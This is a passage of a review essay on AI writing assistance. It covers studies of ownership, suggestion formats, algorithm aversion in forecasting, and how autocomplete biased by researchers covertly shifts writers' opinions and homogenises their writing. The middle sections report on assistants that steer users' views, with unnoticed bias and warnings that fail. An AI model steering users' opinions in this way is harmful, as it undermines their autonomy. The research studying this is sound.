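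One participant in the question group began with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. The chatbot mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared, and the participant turned the idea into a personal security system. Here the chatbot helped by supplying a fact rather than by asking a question. The experiment can't show how much of the group's success came from the questions and how much from the accompanying facts and analogies.

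### A second experiment, with product ideas

Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison with 640 people, who proposed products to sell to university students for under £40. Students rated the ideas. Every group now started from an idea of at most 15 words, which made the comparison fairer. The study also included a sixth group with repeated rewriting, in which participants chose one of three AI proposals, then chose again from that proposal and two new ones.

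The results for quality were similar. Questions raised it by 0.49 standard deviations compared with no AI, a single rewrite by 0.50 and repeated rewriting by 0.39. Suggestions again made no difference (0.04).

Suggestions did better than questions on diversity this time, beating a single rewrite by 1.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for questions. The ordinary chatbot group's ideas were also more diverse than the question group's, but this may not be an advantage, because Maier and colleagues suspect that some of the chatbot's users strayed from the task.

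The question group's sense of ownership was 0.49 standard deviations higher than the single-rewrite group's and 1.33 higher than the repeated-rewriting group's. So people who repeatedly chose among AI proposals felt much less ownership than people who received one rewrite, even though they made more decisions. Perhaps each round of choosing took them further from their original idea, or reminded them that the AI was producing the alternatives.

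The student raters also said whether they would buy the product. Ideas from the question group scored highest, at 2.51, just ahead of repeated rewriting at 2.50. Ideas from people without AI scored 2.34, and single rewrites scored 2.24. Maier and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that a rewrite can raise an idea's scores for originality and usefulness without making people more willing to buy the product.

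### Next sentences and whole paragraphs

An earlier experiment, *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), tested forms of suggestion from the middle of the range. The 131 participants, recruited through a US university's health system, each wrote three argumentative texts of at least 250 words, one without AI, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. Pressing Tab brought up as many as five suggestions from GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. The table shows the changes compared with writing without AI.

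| Outcome | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Text quality (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction (1–20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Perceived ownership (1–20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Writing speed | No significant change | About a fifth faster |

Sentence suggestions lowered quality, although the paper's abstract says only that they did not significantly improve it. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that switching between composing and judging isolated sentences made writers lose their train of thought. A study of email supports this explanation. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu and Jakesch (2023) asked 120 people to answer letters from constituents as if they worked for a legislator. Those with sentence suggestions took longer than those with complete drafts, because they had to plan the reply and decide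 when a suggestion was useful. They felt more in control, but people with complete drafts were more satisfied and produced replies that others rated as more helpful.

Paragraph suggestions mainly helped inexperienced writers. Quality rose by 0.53 points among people who didn't write regularly and by 0.07 among those who did, and it rose by 0.55 among people who had never used writing technology. Professional writers showed no significant change, but there were only about seven of them, too few to conclude much about experts.

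Dhillon and colleagues also report that quality rose when writers moved from sentence to paragraph suggestions and fell when they lost the paragraph suggestions. They interpret the rise as learning and the fall as dependence on the AI, but their design can't establish either. In all three task orders, the paragraph task came either first or straight after the sentence task, and the task without AI came either first or straight after the paragraph task. The effect of the previous task therefore can't be separated from the effect of the current one. Practice with the sentence tool may also have contributed to the gain from paragraph suggestions, since 78 of the 131 participants used it just before the paragraph task.

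It isn't clear that newer models have made sentence suggestions work better. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 people sentence suggestions from GPT-4o. Participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona presented as a writing coach. Compared with the email, perceived ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter, on a seven-point scale. Quality was 0.28 points lower for the proposal and not significantly different for the cover letter. However, workload was about 0.9 points lower for both, whereas the earlier study by Dhillon and colleagues found no significant change. Each condition used a different writing task, which may explain some of these differences. People might feel less ownership of a project proposal than of an email even if they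 write both without AI.

AI help can improve writing overall. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), writers who used one language model scored about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than writers without AI, but their ideas were slightly more alike.

### What makes a text feel like one's own

Perceived ownership may depend simply on how much of the text a person writes. The studies that *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews broadly support this, and it would explain why suggested paragraphs reduced ownership more than suggested sentences did. How people request and insert AI text also matters. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier research where people felt more ownership when they inserted AI suggestions by hand than when the software did it automatically. People also felt more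 ownership of AI-written stories if they had written longer prompts.

In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), writers said that optional suggestions did not reduce their sense of ownership, but that an AI directly inserting or overwriting text intruded on it. *AnchoredAI* (2025) found that attaching AI comments to specific places in the text improved writers' sense of agency and ownership. Such comments are similar to the marked place in the table, since they show where a change might help and leave the new wording to the writer.

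Style also affects how much ownership writers feel. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon gave half their participants suggestions that imitated a sample of their earlier writing. This raised ownership by 0.43 points, even though the share of AI text in the final version also rose by five percentage points. However, *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) found that personalised AI undermined ownership in writing. Its assistant generated whole paragraphs from source documents, so composing someone's argument for them may threaten ownership more than imitating their phrasing does.

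The results also depend on how researchers ask about ownership. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), 401 people wrote about what they were grateful for. Some received reflective questions, and others received text that they could insert with the Tab key. People who received questions claimed more ownership on a slider that divided it between "me" and the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly on a separate scale for how much the text felt like their own. The slider measures ownership relative to the AI, and someone can give the AI some credit and still feel that the text is theirs.

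Among people who could insert text, those who accepted a larger share of the suggestions tended to report less ownership on the slider (correlation −0.43). Accepting suggestions may have reduced their sense of ownership, or people who already felt less attached to their text may have accepted more.

### Text that appears only as the writer takes part

A writer can accept a suggested paragraph or rewrite with one click. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes two techniques that make this harder. It illustrates both with an imaginary Wikipedia editor, Alex, who wants a more structured and engaging introduction to an article about the book *Six Thinking Hats*.

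With the first technique, Alex types the chatbot's answer herself, whereas an ordinary chatbot would give her a finished paragraph. Buttons like the word predictions on a phone show how the model would continue. She types "The book", taps the buttons for its title and author, and chooses "presents" over "revolutionized". The next buttons are "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". Seeing them, she realises that she hasn't decided what should be engaging about the introduction, so she goes back to the article to find out what matters most about the book.

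With the second technique, the program highlights words that Alex might want to change. When she points at a highlighted "and", she sees the word "is". This suggests that the sentence could say more about the book itself, so she rewrites it with a different word, "describes". She can also see an alternative for any word that isn't highlighted, but the program never inserts anything.

Arnold and Kim propose a measure of how much interaction a tool requires:

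amplification ratio = entropy of the system's output ÷ entropy of the user's input

Entropy here is an amount of information, measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit. Suppose a paragraph contains 300 bits. If the writer gets it by choosing between "accept" and "reject", she contributes one bit and the ratio is 300. If she builds it through 60 choices, each among four equally likely options and so carrying two bits, she contributes 120 bits and the ratio is 2.5. These numbers are illustrative, and Arnold and Kim did not calculate the ratio for their own tools.

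Arnold and Kim's case study shows that both techniques are feasible and illustrates how they might lead a writer to reconsider a vague request. It can't show that they do, because Alex is a fictional writer and Arnold and Kim chose where she pauses. They and a few other people have tried the tools informally. They found both useful for trimming and clarifying sentences, and the prediction buttons useful for first drafts, but neither helped with larger revisions.

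A real writer in a hurry could also tap the first button every time and end up with almost what the chatbot would have written. The ratio would still be low, because it counts choices and not the thought behind them. The product experiment also gives reason for caution, because its repeated-rewriting group made more choices than the single-rewrite group but felt less ownership. However, that group chose among whole proposals, and choosing words one at a time may feel different.

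### Ways to control a suggestion

Suggestions come in different forms, and controls determine what people can do with them. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviews 134 papers from human–computer interaction conferences and catalogues the controls they describe. It distinguishes control, the concrete means of carrying out an intention, from *agency*, which is starting an action intentionally and feeling that one is directing it.

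Someone who receives an AI-written paragraph about the wheelchair sensors could edit, accept or reject it. They could also change the prompt or a setting, for example to get a shorter text or a cheaper design, or step in while the AI is still writing. Some systems let people choose a level of support, such as questions instead of paragraphs. Others adjust the level automatically, and some of these let the user override the adjustment.

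These controls apply at different stages. Accepting or rejecting lets people decide whether to use a proposal but not what it contains. Prompts and settings influence the content, but only if people know what they want before they see it. Editing comes after the proposal appears and requires enough knowledge to notice what is wrong.

The review describes what designers have built and doesn't test which controls work best. Some of its classifications are questionable. It lists the experiment by Dhillon and colleagues as an example of proactive AI, although writers had to press a key to see a suggestion. It also cites the experiment as a case of users controlling the level of assistance, but the researchers assigned it.

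### How far the case for human-led forms goes

The experiments by Maier and colleagues support using questions to suggest ideas, at least when the questions come with useful facts and analogies. They don't support the broader claim that people do better whenever the AI leaves the work to them, because tips also did that and did not significantly improve the ideas in either experiment.

Questions may not be best for the people who most need help. The less experienced writers in Dhillon's study gained most from whole paragraphs. Questions require people to find a good answer and put it into words, which some of them find difficult. Maier and colleagues tested members of the public and note that experts might respond differently, since they are better at judging what an AI proposes. Maier and colleagues also expect questions to be less useful in programming and other work where correctness and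 speed matter more than originality.

Bui and colleagues found that positive feelings after gratitude writing increased more among people who received text to insert than among those who received questions, even though questions should suit a task meant for reflection rather than polished text. People who received text also rated their tool as more usable. In their comments, 12% of the people with questions said the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those with insertable text. These differences may not be due only to the type of help, because the text appeared after one second without typing and the questions after 20, and some people never noticed the questions or couldn't get them to work. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either kind of help was better than none.

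AI assistance can also make writing take longer. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), students with more access to a language model spent longer on their essays on average. People have to prompt an AI and then read and evaluate its output, so using one doesn't necessarily save time. If it asks questions, they also have to answer them.

The strongest argument for accepting these drawbacks is that people may put more effort into ideas that feel like their own. Maier and colleagues give this as a reason to care about ownership, but their experiments ended once participants had submitted their ideas and answered a questionnaire, so nobody had to build the product or defend it to a sceptical manager. We still don't know whether feeling half a standard deviation more ownership would make people more likely to follow through on their ideas.

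For the late-project email, a complete draft makes sense if the employee already knows what she wants to say. She can check it in a minute, and she may not care whether every sentence feels like hers. If she hasn't decided whether to ask the client to agree to a new date, she may accept whatever the draft says before she has thought about it. Answering a question would then take more effort, but she needs to do that thinking.

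## Whether a suggestion that can be refused still steers

The employee who hasn't decided whether to ask for a new date can delete any draft the program gives her. This is the usual defence of soft intervention, and it has three steps:

1. The user can refuse any suggestion.
2. Whoever can refuse a suggestion controls the result.
3. So the user controls the result.

Users may believe that an assistant didn't influence them if they refused some of its suggestions. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side. One participant denied that the assistant had influenced the text, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

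The first step is true of any soft intervention by definition. The second is doubtful, because refusing a suggestion removes it without putting anything better in its place. Suppose the employee could send five different emails, with these invented values for how well each would serve her:

| Email | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new date and a call to discuss it | 9 |
| Proposes a new date | 8 |
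| Apologises and promises a date next week | 6 |
| Reports the delay and nothing else | 5 |
| Blames the client | 1 |

Alone, she would write the email worth 8, but the effort would take away 4 points and leave her with 4. She therefore gains by accepting any draft worth more than 4, and refuses only the one that blames the client. Her veto guarantees her at least 4 points, but the program still steers the outcome by determining which of the other four drafts the client reads. If it drafts the bare report, she reasonably accepts it because she comes out a point ahead, and the client gets a worse email than she would have written.

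### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether suggestions that writers can refuse still steer their opinions. They asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey after the cursor. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

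Independent judges then labelled every sentence. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Participants often refused suggestions. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. About one in four accepted no suggestions at all, and people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer. But few participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. Even among those whose views the suggestions contradicted, only 30% did.

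The assistant also affected people's stated beliefs. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

This study didn't measure opinions beforehand, and the suggestions might have changed minds simply by supplying arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed both problems in two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 and described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without AI. The effect was weaker in another group, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

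The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words. These people chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the other participants from the start. But if people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less, as in the 2023 study, that difference would tend to hide a shift towards the AI's position rather than create one.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who saw biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the views of those who saw no suggestions did not change. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*,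 about three-quarters of participants given AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

Nobody yet knows why the warnings failed. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the favoured arguments easier to recall. Knowing about the bias would not obviously stop any of these. The experiments measured only short-term effects and used models configured to take a side. In the 2023 study, 86% of the suggested full sentences supported the intended view. The results are therefore better evidence of how far autocomplete can steer people than of how far an ordinary assistant steers them.

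### How influence gets past a veto

One way a suggestion can still steer people who are free to refuse it is *anchoring*, the pull that the first idea they see has on their later thinking. Designers call a similar effect *fixation*, in which people unintentionally stick to existing ideas. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), 60 people with some design experience had 20 minutes to sketch avatars for a kind, intelligent chatbot. All of them first saw an example robot, and raters later checked the sketches for 14 of its features. A third of the participants could use the image generator Midjourney, a third Google's image search, and a third had no help.

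According to the paper's statistical model, a typical sketch repeated roughly 24% of the example's features without help, 33% with image search and 35% with AI images. Participants' prompts partly explain the repetition with AI. More than half mentioned a robot or chatbot, and 44% of the resulting images were humanoid robots resembling the example. Some participants avoided copying the example but copied the AI's images instead. Being able to refuse an image didn't prevent this. An image could enter a sketch only if the participant drew it, but by then it had already influenced them.

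An AI's suggestion still influences people who have already formed their own answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed.

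The choice of which options appear can also steer people, even if they judge every option on its merits. Bhat and colleagues sorted the text from 1,291 of the 2023 writing sessions into 20 topics. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only words they had typed themselves.

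Part of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because autocomplete continues what a writer has already begun. Someone who types "teenagers get addicted" will see suggestions about addiction. But this influence can't explain why the two groups with AI, which the researchers formed at random, wrote about systematically different topics.

The interviews suggest how this happened. One person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media ended up discussing fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a rebuttal, so it still determined their subject. Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting by news media, which can influence which topics people think about without settling their opinions.

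Accepting a suggestion also saves effort. One interviewee said it was harder to come up with a sentence than to read one and decide whether to agree. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant shifted the opinion expressed in people's posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1 if they finished within 160 seconds, and by 0.20 if they took four to six minutes. Haste therefore explains some of the influence, but the assistant still affected the slower writers, who had ample time to write five sentences.

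People with AI took about 31% of their text from it, on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner, so it probably saved them less effort than they felt it did. Much of the time they saved on writing went into reading suggestions. Bhat and colleagues describe writers as shifting from asking themselves what they think about a subject to asking whether they agree with the sentence on the screen.

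Finally, *defaults* take effect if a person does nothing. Grey autocomplete text isn't strictly a default, since it vanishes when the writer types on, although one interviewee described it as one. A draft already in the text box is much closer to a default, because it stays until someone changes it.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write a paragraph on a political proposal, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. An AI model then produced another paragraph from their views, and the researchers asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Convenience may explain why they edited so little, but it can't easily explain their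 preference, because they had already done the writing.

Separate readers, who didn't know about the AI, rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a warning about this before they edited. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which paragraph they preferred.

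Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept such text. That conclusion may be premature, because a general warning doesn't show a writer which sentence goes too far. The AI's text may also exaggerate the writer's opinion less than the study suggests, because the study compared it with the writer's own paragraph, and a hesitant paragraph can understate a firm opinion. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better.

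### Texts that grow more alike

An employee can reject a draft that sounds wrong to her, but she judges each draft on its own and can't see that thousands of other people are sending something similar. This happened in the experiments by Maier and colleagues, where the rewritten product ideas became more alike even though each participant could have edited them.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether suggestions that writers could refuse still steered their writing. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was not told to favour American content. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, Indian and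 American texts scored 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The Indian texts moved further towards unassisted American writing than the American texts did towards unassisted Indian writing.

The statistical test treated thousands of overlapping pairs of texts as independent, so the result is less certain than its tiny *p*-value implies. A different test also supported the result. A program that guessed the writer's country from leave-request emails was right 82.9% of the time when they were written without AI and 60% when they were written with it, although these emails had little reason to mention food or festivals.

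Participants resisted the obvious suggestions fairly well. The AI always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but 13.9% of Indians chose it with AI, compared with 12.5% without. No Indian participant chose sushi without AI and three did with it, which is too few to conclude much. Participants resisted subtler changes less. Someone who would never accept Christmas as their favourite festival has no particular reason to refuse "family gatherings" in a description of Diwali. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI tended to describe worship and rituals, while those with AI wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

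Röttger and colleagues found a similar narrowing in how readers perceived writers. When writers used AI, readers' impressions varied less from writer to writer on 22 of 29 characteristics, partly because the AI changed weak paragraphs more than strong ones. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Hesitant writers may welcome this, but it makes apparent confidence a less reliable sign of who is actually sure.

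### Measuring how much of a suggestion remains

The usual measures of reliance need a correct answer, which essays and emails rarely have. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, instead measured how closely a text resembles the suggestion. Their 47 participants read a short story and did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. One of the four measures was word overlap:

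word overlap = distinct words found in both texts ÷ distinct words found in either text

Two people writing about the same story will share some words anyway, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with texts by unassisted writers, who had never seen it. Average word overlap with the suggestion was 0.093 for texts written without AI and 0.108 for texts written with it. If the suggestion and the text each had 100 distinct words, they would share about 17 words without AI and 19 or 20 with it. Texts written with AI were also closer to the suggestion in structure and sentiment, but the increase in similarity of meaning was not significant.

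Complete answers left clearer traces than bullet points did. However, participants received complete answers only for the analytical task and bullet points only for the creative one, so the task may explain the difference.

The paper's title mentions over-reliance, but the researchers say they measured adoption. The study could not have detected over-reliance in the sense of following wrong output, because they had checked that the suggestions were accurate. Measuring similarity can also miss influence, since a writer may restate a suggested argument in mostly different words. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed described doing this: "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

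Showing people their similarity scores may make them more aware of what they borrow, but it won't necessarily make them borrow less. When Welzel and Vincent gave four students an editor with live scores, one of them looked at the scores and said they could rely on the AI more.

### Nudges, advisers and blank pages

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein defend arranging choices so that people tend to choose well. An arrangement counts as a nudge only if avoiding it takes little effort or money. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria qualifies, but banning junk food does not. Autocomplete easily meets this condition. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants who rejected a suggestion usually did so within half a second, by continuing to type.

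The objection is that a suggestion can be easy to refuse even when its influence is hard to see. A customer can see where the fruit is, but Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model's preference for certain opinions may be hidden from its users and even from its developers. People can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed. The failure of the warnings also suggests that an assistant could be easy to refuse, come with a notice about its bias, and still change what people think.

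Defenders of nudges reply that nobody can avoid influencing people. A cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, and the placement affects what people choose. People facing an empty text box tend to write whatever comes to mind first, and a colleague who reads the employee's draft will influence it. This is a good answer to anyone who demands suggestions with no influence, because that standard would also rule out asking a colleague.

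Not all influence is equally acceptable. People's views shifted less when they read the AI's arguments as a list than when they met them in autocomplete, so designers can choose forms that steer less. Scale also matters, because one model can give millions of people the same bias, whereas the employee's colleagues have different biases, and she probably knows some of them. Naaman, an author of both autocomplete studies, told Science News that changing 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania could flip an election. A half-point shift in a survey taken after writing an essay is far from a changed vote, but many small shifts in the same direction don't cancel out as shifts from different advisers might.

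Designers also cannot count on users to choose the tool that steers less. Röttger and colleagues built a version that generated several paragraphs and selected the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%, probably because the selected paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident.

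### One option, three options and a finished draft

The value of a veto depends on what other options the person can see and how much work it takes to refuse. If the program suggests only one email, which reports the delay without proposing a new date, the employee's alternative is to write her own. She accepts the suggestion because it is worth 5 to her and writing her own is worth 4. She may never consider proposing a new date, especially if she hadn't yet decided what the email was for. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a polished early answer does the most harm at this stage, because it makes decisions the user hasn't yet made.

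Suppose the program ranks three drafts, worth 5, 6 and 8. If she reads them all, she sends the one that proposes a date, without having to write it herself. If she takes the first one that beats writing her own, the ranking determines which one she sends. If none of the three proposes a date, the extra drafts add little. Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives and showing how each would change the surrounding text. That seems sensible, provided the drafts differ in substance as well as tone, but neither they nor the other researchers discussed here compared a ranked list with a single suggestion.

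A draft already in the text box is the hardest suggestion to refuse, because keeping it takes no action and improving it requires the writer to spot what is wrong or missing in fluent prose. But a draft based on the writer's own text should steer her less. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI paragraphs changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points when the model was given only how strongly the writer agreed with the proposal, and by 10.2 when it was given the writer's bullet points. When it was given the writer's full paragraph, the change was 4.8 to 6 points.

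The power to refuse therefore protects the employee less than the three-step argument implies. She still makes the decision and can reject whatever she recognises as unacceptable, so a draft that blames the client never gets sent. But she may not have seen the best option, and she may miss a shift in tone or emphasis. Her veto is more useful if she decides what she wants before reading the draft. If she has already written "ask for 14 March" on a notepad, she will see at once that the draft leaves out that request.

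## How the right to modify an output changes willingness to use it

The employee can usually edit the draft as well as delete it. That right may matter even before she reads the draft, because people seem more willing to use a system if they can change its output. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, where researchers can later check each number against the outcome, so they can pay people for accuracy and see whether accepting a model's help was a good decision.

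### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, and called this *algorithm aversion*. Most participants chose the model's forecasts when they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had watched it forecast were much more likely to choose a human's forecasts, even if they had seen the model outperform the human. They also tolerated larger mistakes from the human more readily than smaller ones from the model.

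Other researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" more loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to under-reliance from any cause, counting every rejection of correct advice. It reports a rate of about 45% in an aircraft-identification task, both among the general public and at the US Military Academy. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, complain that people cite the 2015 paper as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. Their own work found that people prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people. Kotzian (2025) concludes from the recent literature that algorithm aversion depends on the situation and is not a robust general finding.

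### Three kinds of control

A user can have *output control*, the right to change what a model produces, and *process control*, a say in how the model works. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) draw this distinction in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, though they call the first "outcome control". The employee has output control if she can edit the draft, and process control if she can choose which language model writes it or which of her old emails it imitates. The freedom to decide whether to use the model at all is separate, so she may have both kinds of control and still be unable to turn the assistant off.

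The experiments below vary output and process control, and most of them measure how many people then choose to use the model.

### Small adjustments to a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies with the same task. Participants saw nine facts about a real American high-school student, such as their favourite subject and their family's socio-economic status, and estimated the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. (A student at the 60th percentile scored higher than about 60% of test-takers.) A statistical model made its own estimates from the same facts, and participants learned that these were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

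In the first two studies, most participants decided once, before making 20 forecasts, whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. In the first study, the bonus was $5 for an average error of at most 5 percentiles, fell by $1 for every further 5 percentiles, and reached zero above 25. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

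| Study | Changes allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people in a university laboratory) | None | 32% |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| 2 (816 people online) | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

In both studies, the groups that could make changes forecast more accurately and earned more. They did better because fewer of their members rejected the model, not because they were good at correcting it. People who rejected the model made their forecasts without seeing its estimates, and some of those forecasts were far off.

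A fourth group in the first study was not asked to choose whether to use the model. They saw all of its estimates and could change them as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 in the group that made its own forecasts without seeing the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that these participants anchored on the model's estimates. Anchoring improved their accuracy because the model's forecasts were better than their own, and none of them had an average error above 28 percentiles.

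The second study's most surprising result is how little the size of the limit mattered. Someone who could move each forecast by only 2 percentiles could at best have reduced an average error of 17.5 to 15.5. Yet allowing this adjustment raised the share choosing the model from 47% to 68%, and those who chose it used only 1.3 of their 2 percentiles on average. Such a small possible gain in accuracy can hardly explain the increase. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it. They tested only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so a limit of 1 might have put people off, and a limit of 20 might have attracted more.

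### After people have seen the errors

Algorithm aversion appears after people see a model make mistakes, but participants in the first two studies chose a forecasting method before they had any feedback. The third study, with 818 people online, therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half the participants had to accept the model's estimates, a quarter could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round.

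More than 80% of every group chose to use the model in some way. People who had been able to make changes were more satisfied with their method, and the 10-percentile limit made no difference to satisfaction. They were also more likely to choose the model unchanged for the second round (30%, against 12% of those forced to accept it). This could mean that a little control makes people think better of a model, but the people forced to accept it had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't found out how badly they would do.

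The limit did matter for accuracy. In the second round, average error was 17.9 for people who changed the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles, about the same as the 18.2 for those who left the estimates alone. It was 20.3 for people who made changes freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own forecasts. People chose their own methods, so differences between them may explain part of this. However, Dietvorst and colleagues had varied which kind of change they offered, and participants offered limited changes did better than those offered unlimited ones.

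People are more willing to use forecasts they can modify, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or another person. In a supplementary study, letting participants change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. Perhaps people dislike committing to any judgement they can't change.

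### Choosing how the model works

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test of output control with online participants and also tested process control. They only partly confirmed the earlier effect, and they stress how hard it was to reproduce results from crowdsourced experiments. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model reduced aversion, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. People who had both output and process control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one.

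That last result fits the insensitivity to limits, since in both cases additional control had little further effect. It is less clear why letting people choose an algorithm works when letting them change its inputs doesn't. Few members of the public are likely to have had good reason to prefer one training algorithm to another, so the choice probably mattered to them for some reason other than its effect on accuracy.

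Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) report a similar result for share-price forecasts in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*. In their experiment, 157 German students forecast a price over ten periods and were paid for accuracy. The model was chosen by 44% of students when they couldn't influence it, 69% when they could change its forecasts by up to €5, and 58% when they could instead decide, once, how much weight it gave to market sentiment. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that control over outputs works better than control over inputs. With only about 52 students per group, though, the 11-point difference between the two could easily be chance.

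Process control may have other benefits. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), business forecasters who can choose a model and its settings tend to be more satisfied and to make fewer changes to its forecasts afterwards. They are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always pick the best one.

### Whether an explanation can replace the right to adjust

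People might want to change a model's forecasts only because they can't see how it makes them. If so, they shouldn't need to change the forecasts of a model they can understand. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, with 280 people who forecast how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. The scheme averaged 190 rentals an hour, and participants learned that the model's average error was 80.

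The model added up separate effects for six factors, including temperature, wind and time of day, so six simple charts could show exactly how it worked. About half the participants saw these charts. Bohlen and colleagues also divided participants into three groups, which could change the model's forecasts freely, by up to 50 bicycles, or not at all. As in the earlier studies, participants who could change forecasts freely did not choose whether to use the model.

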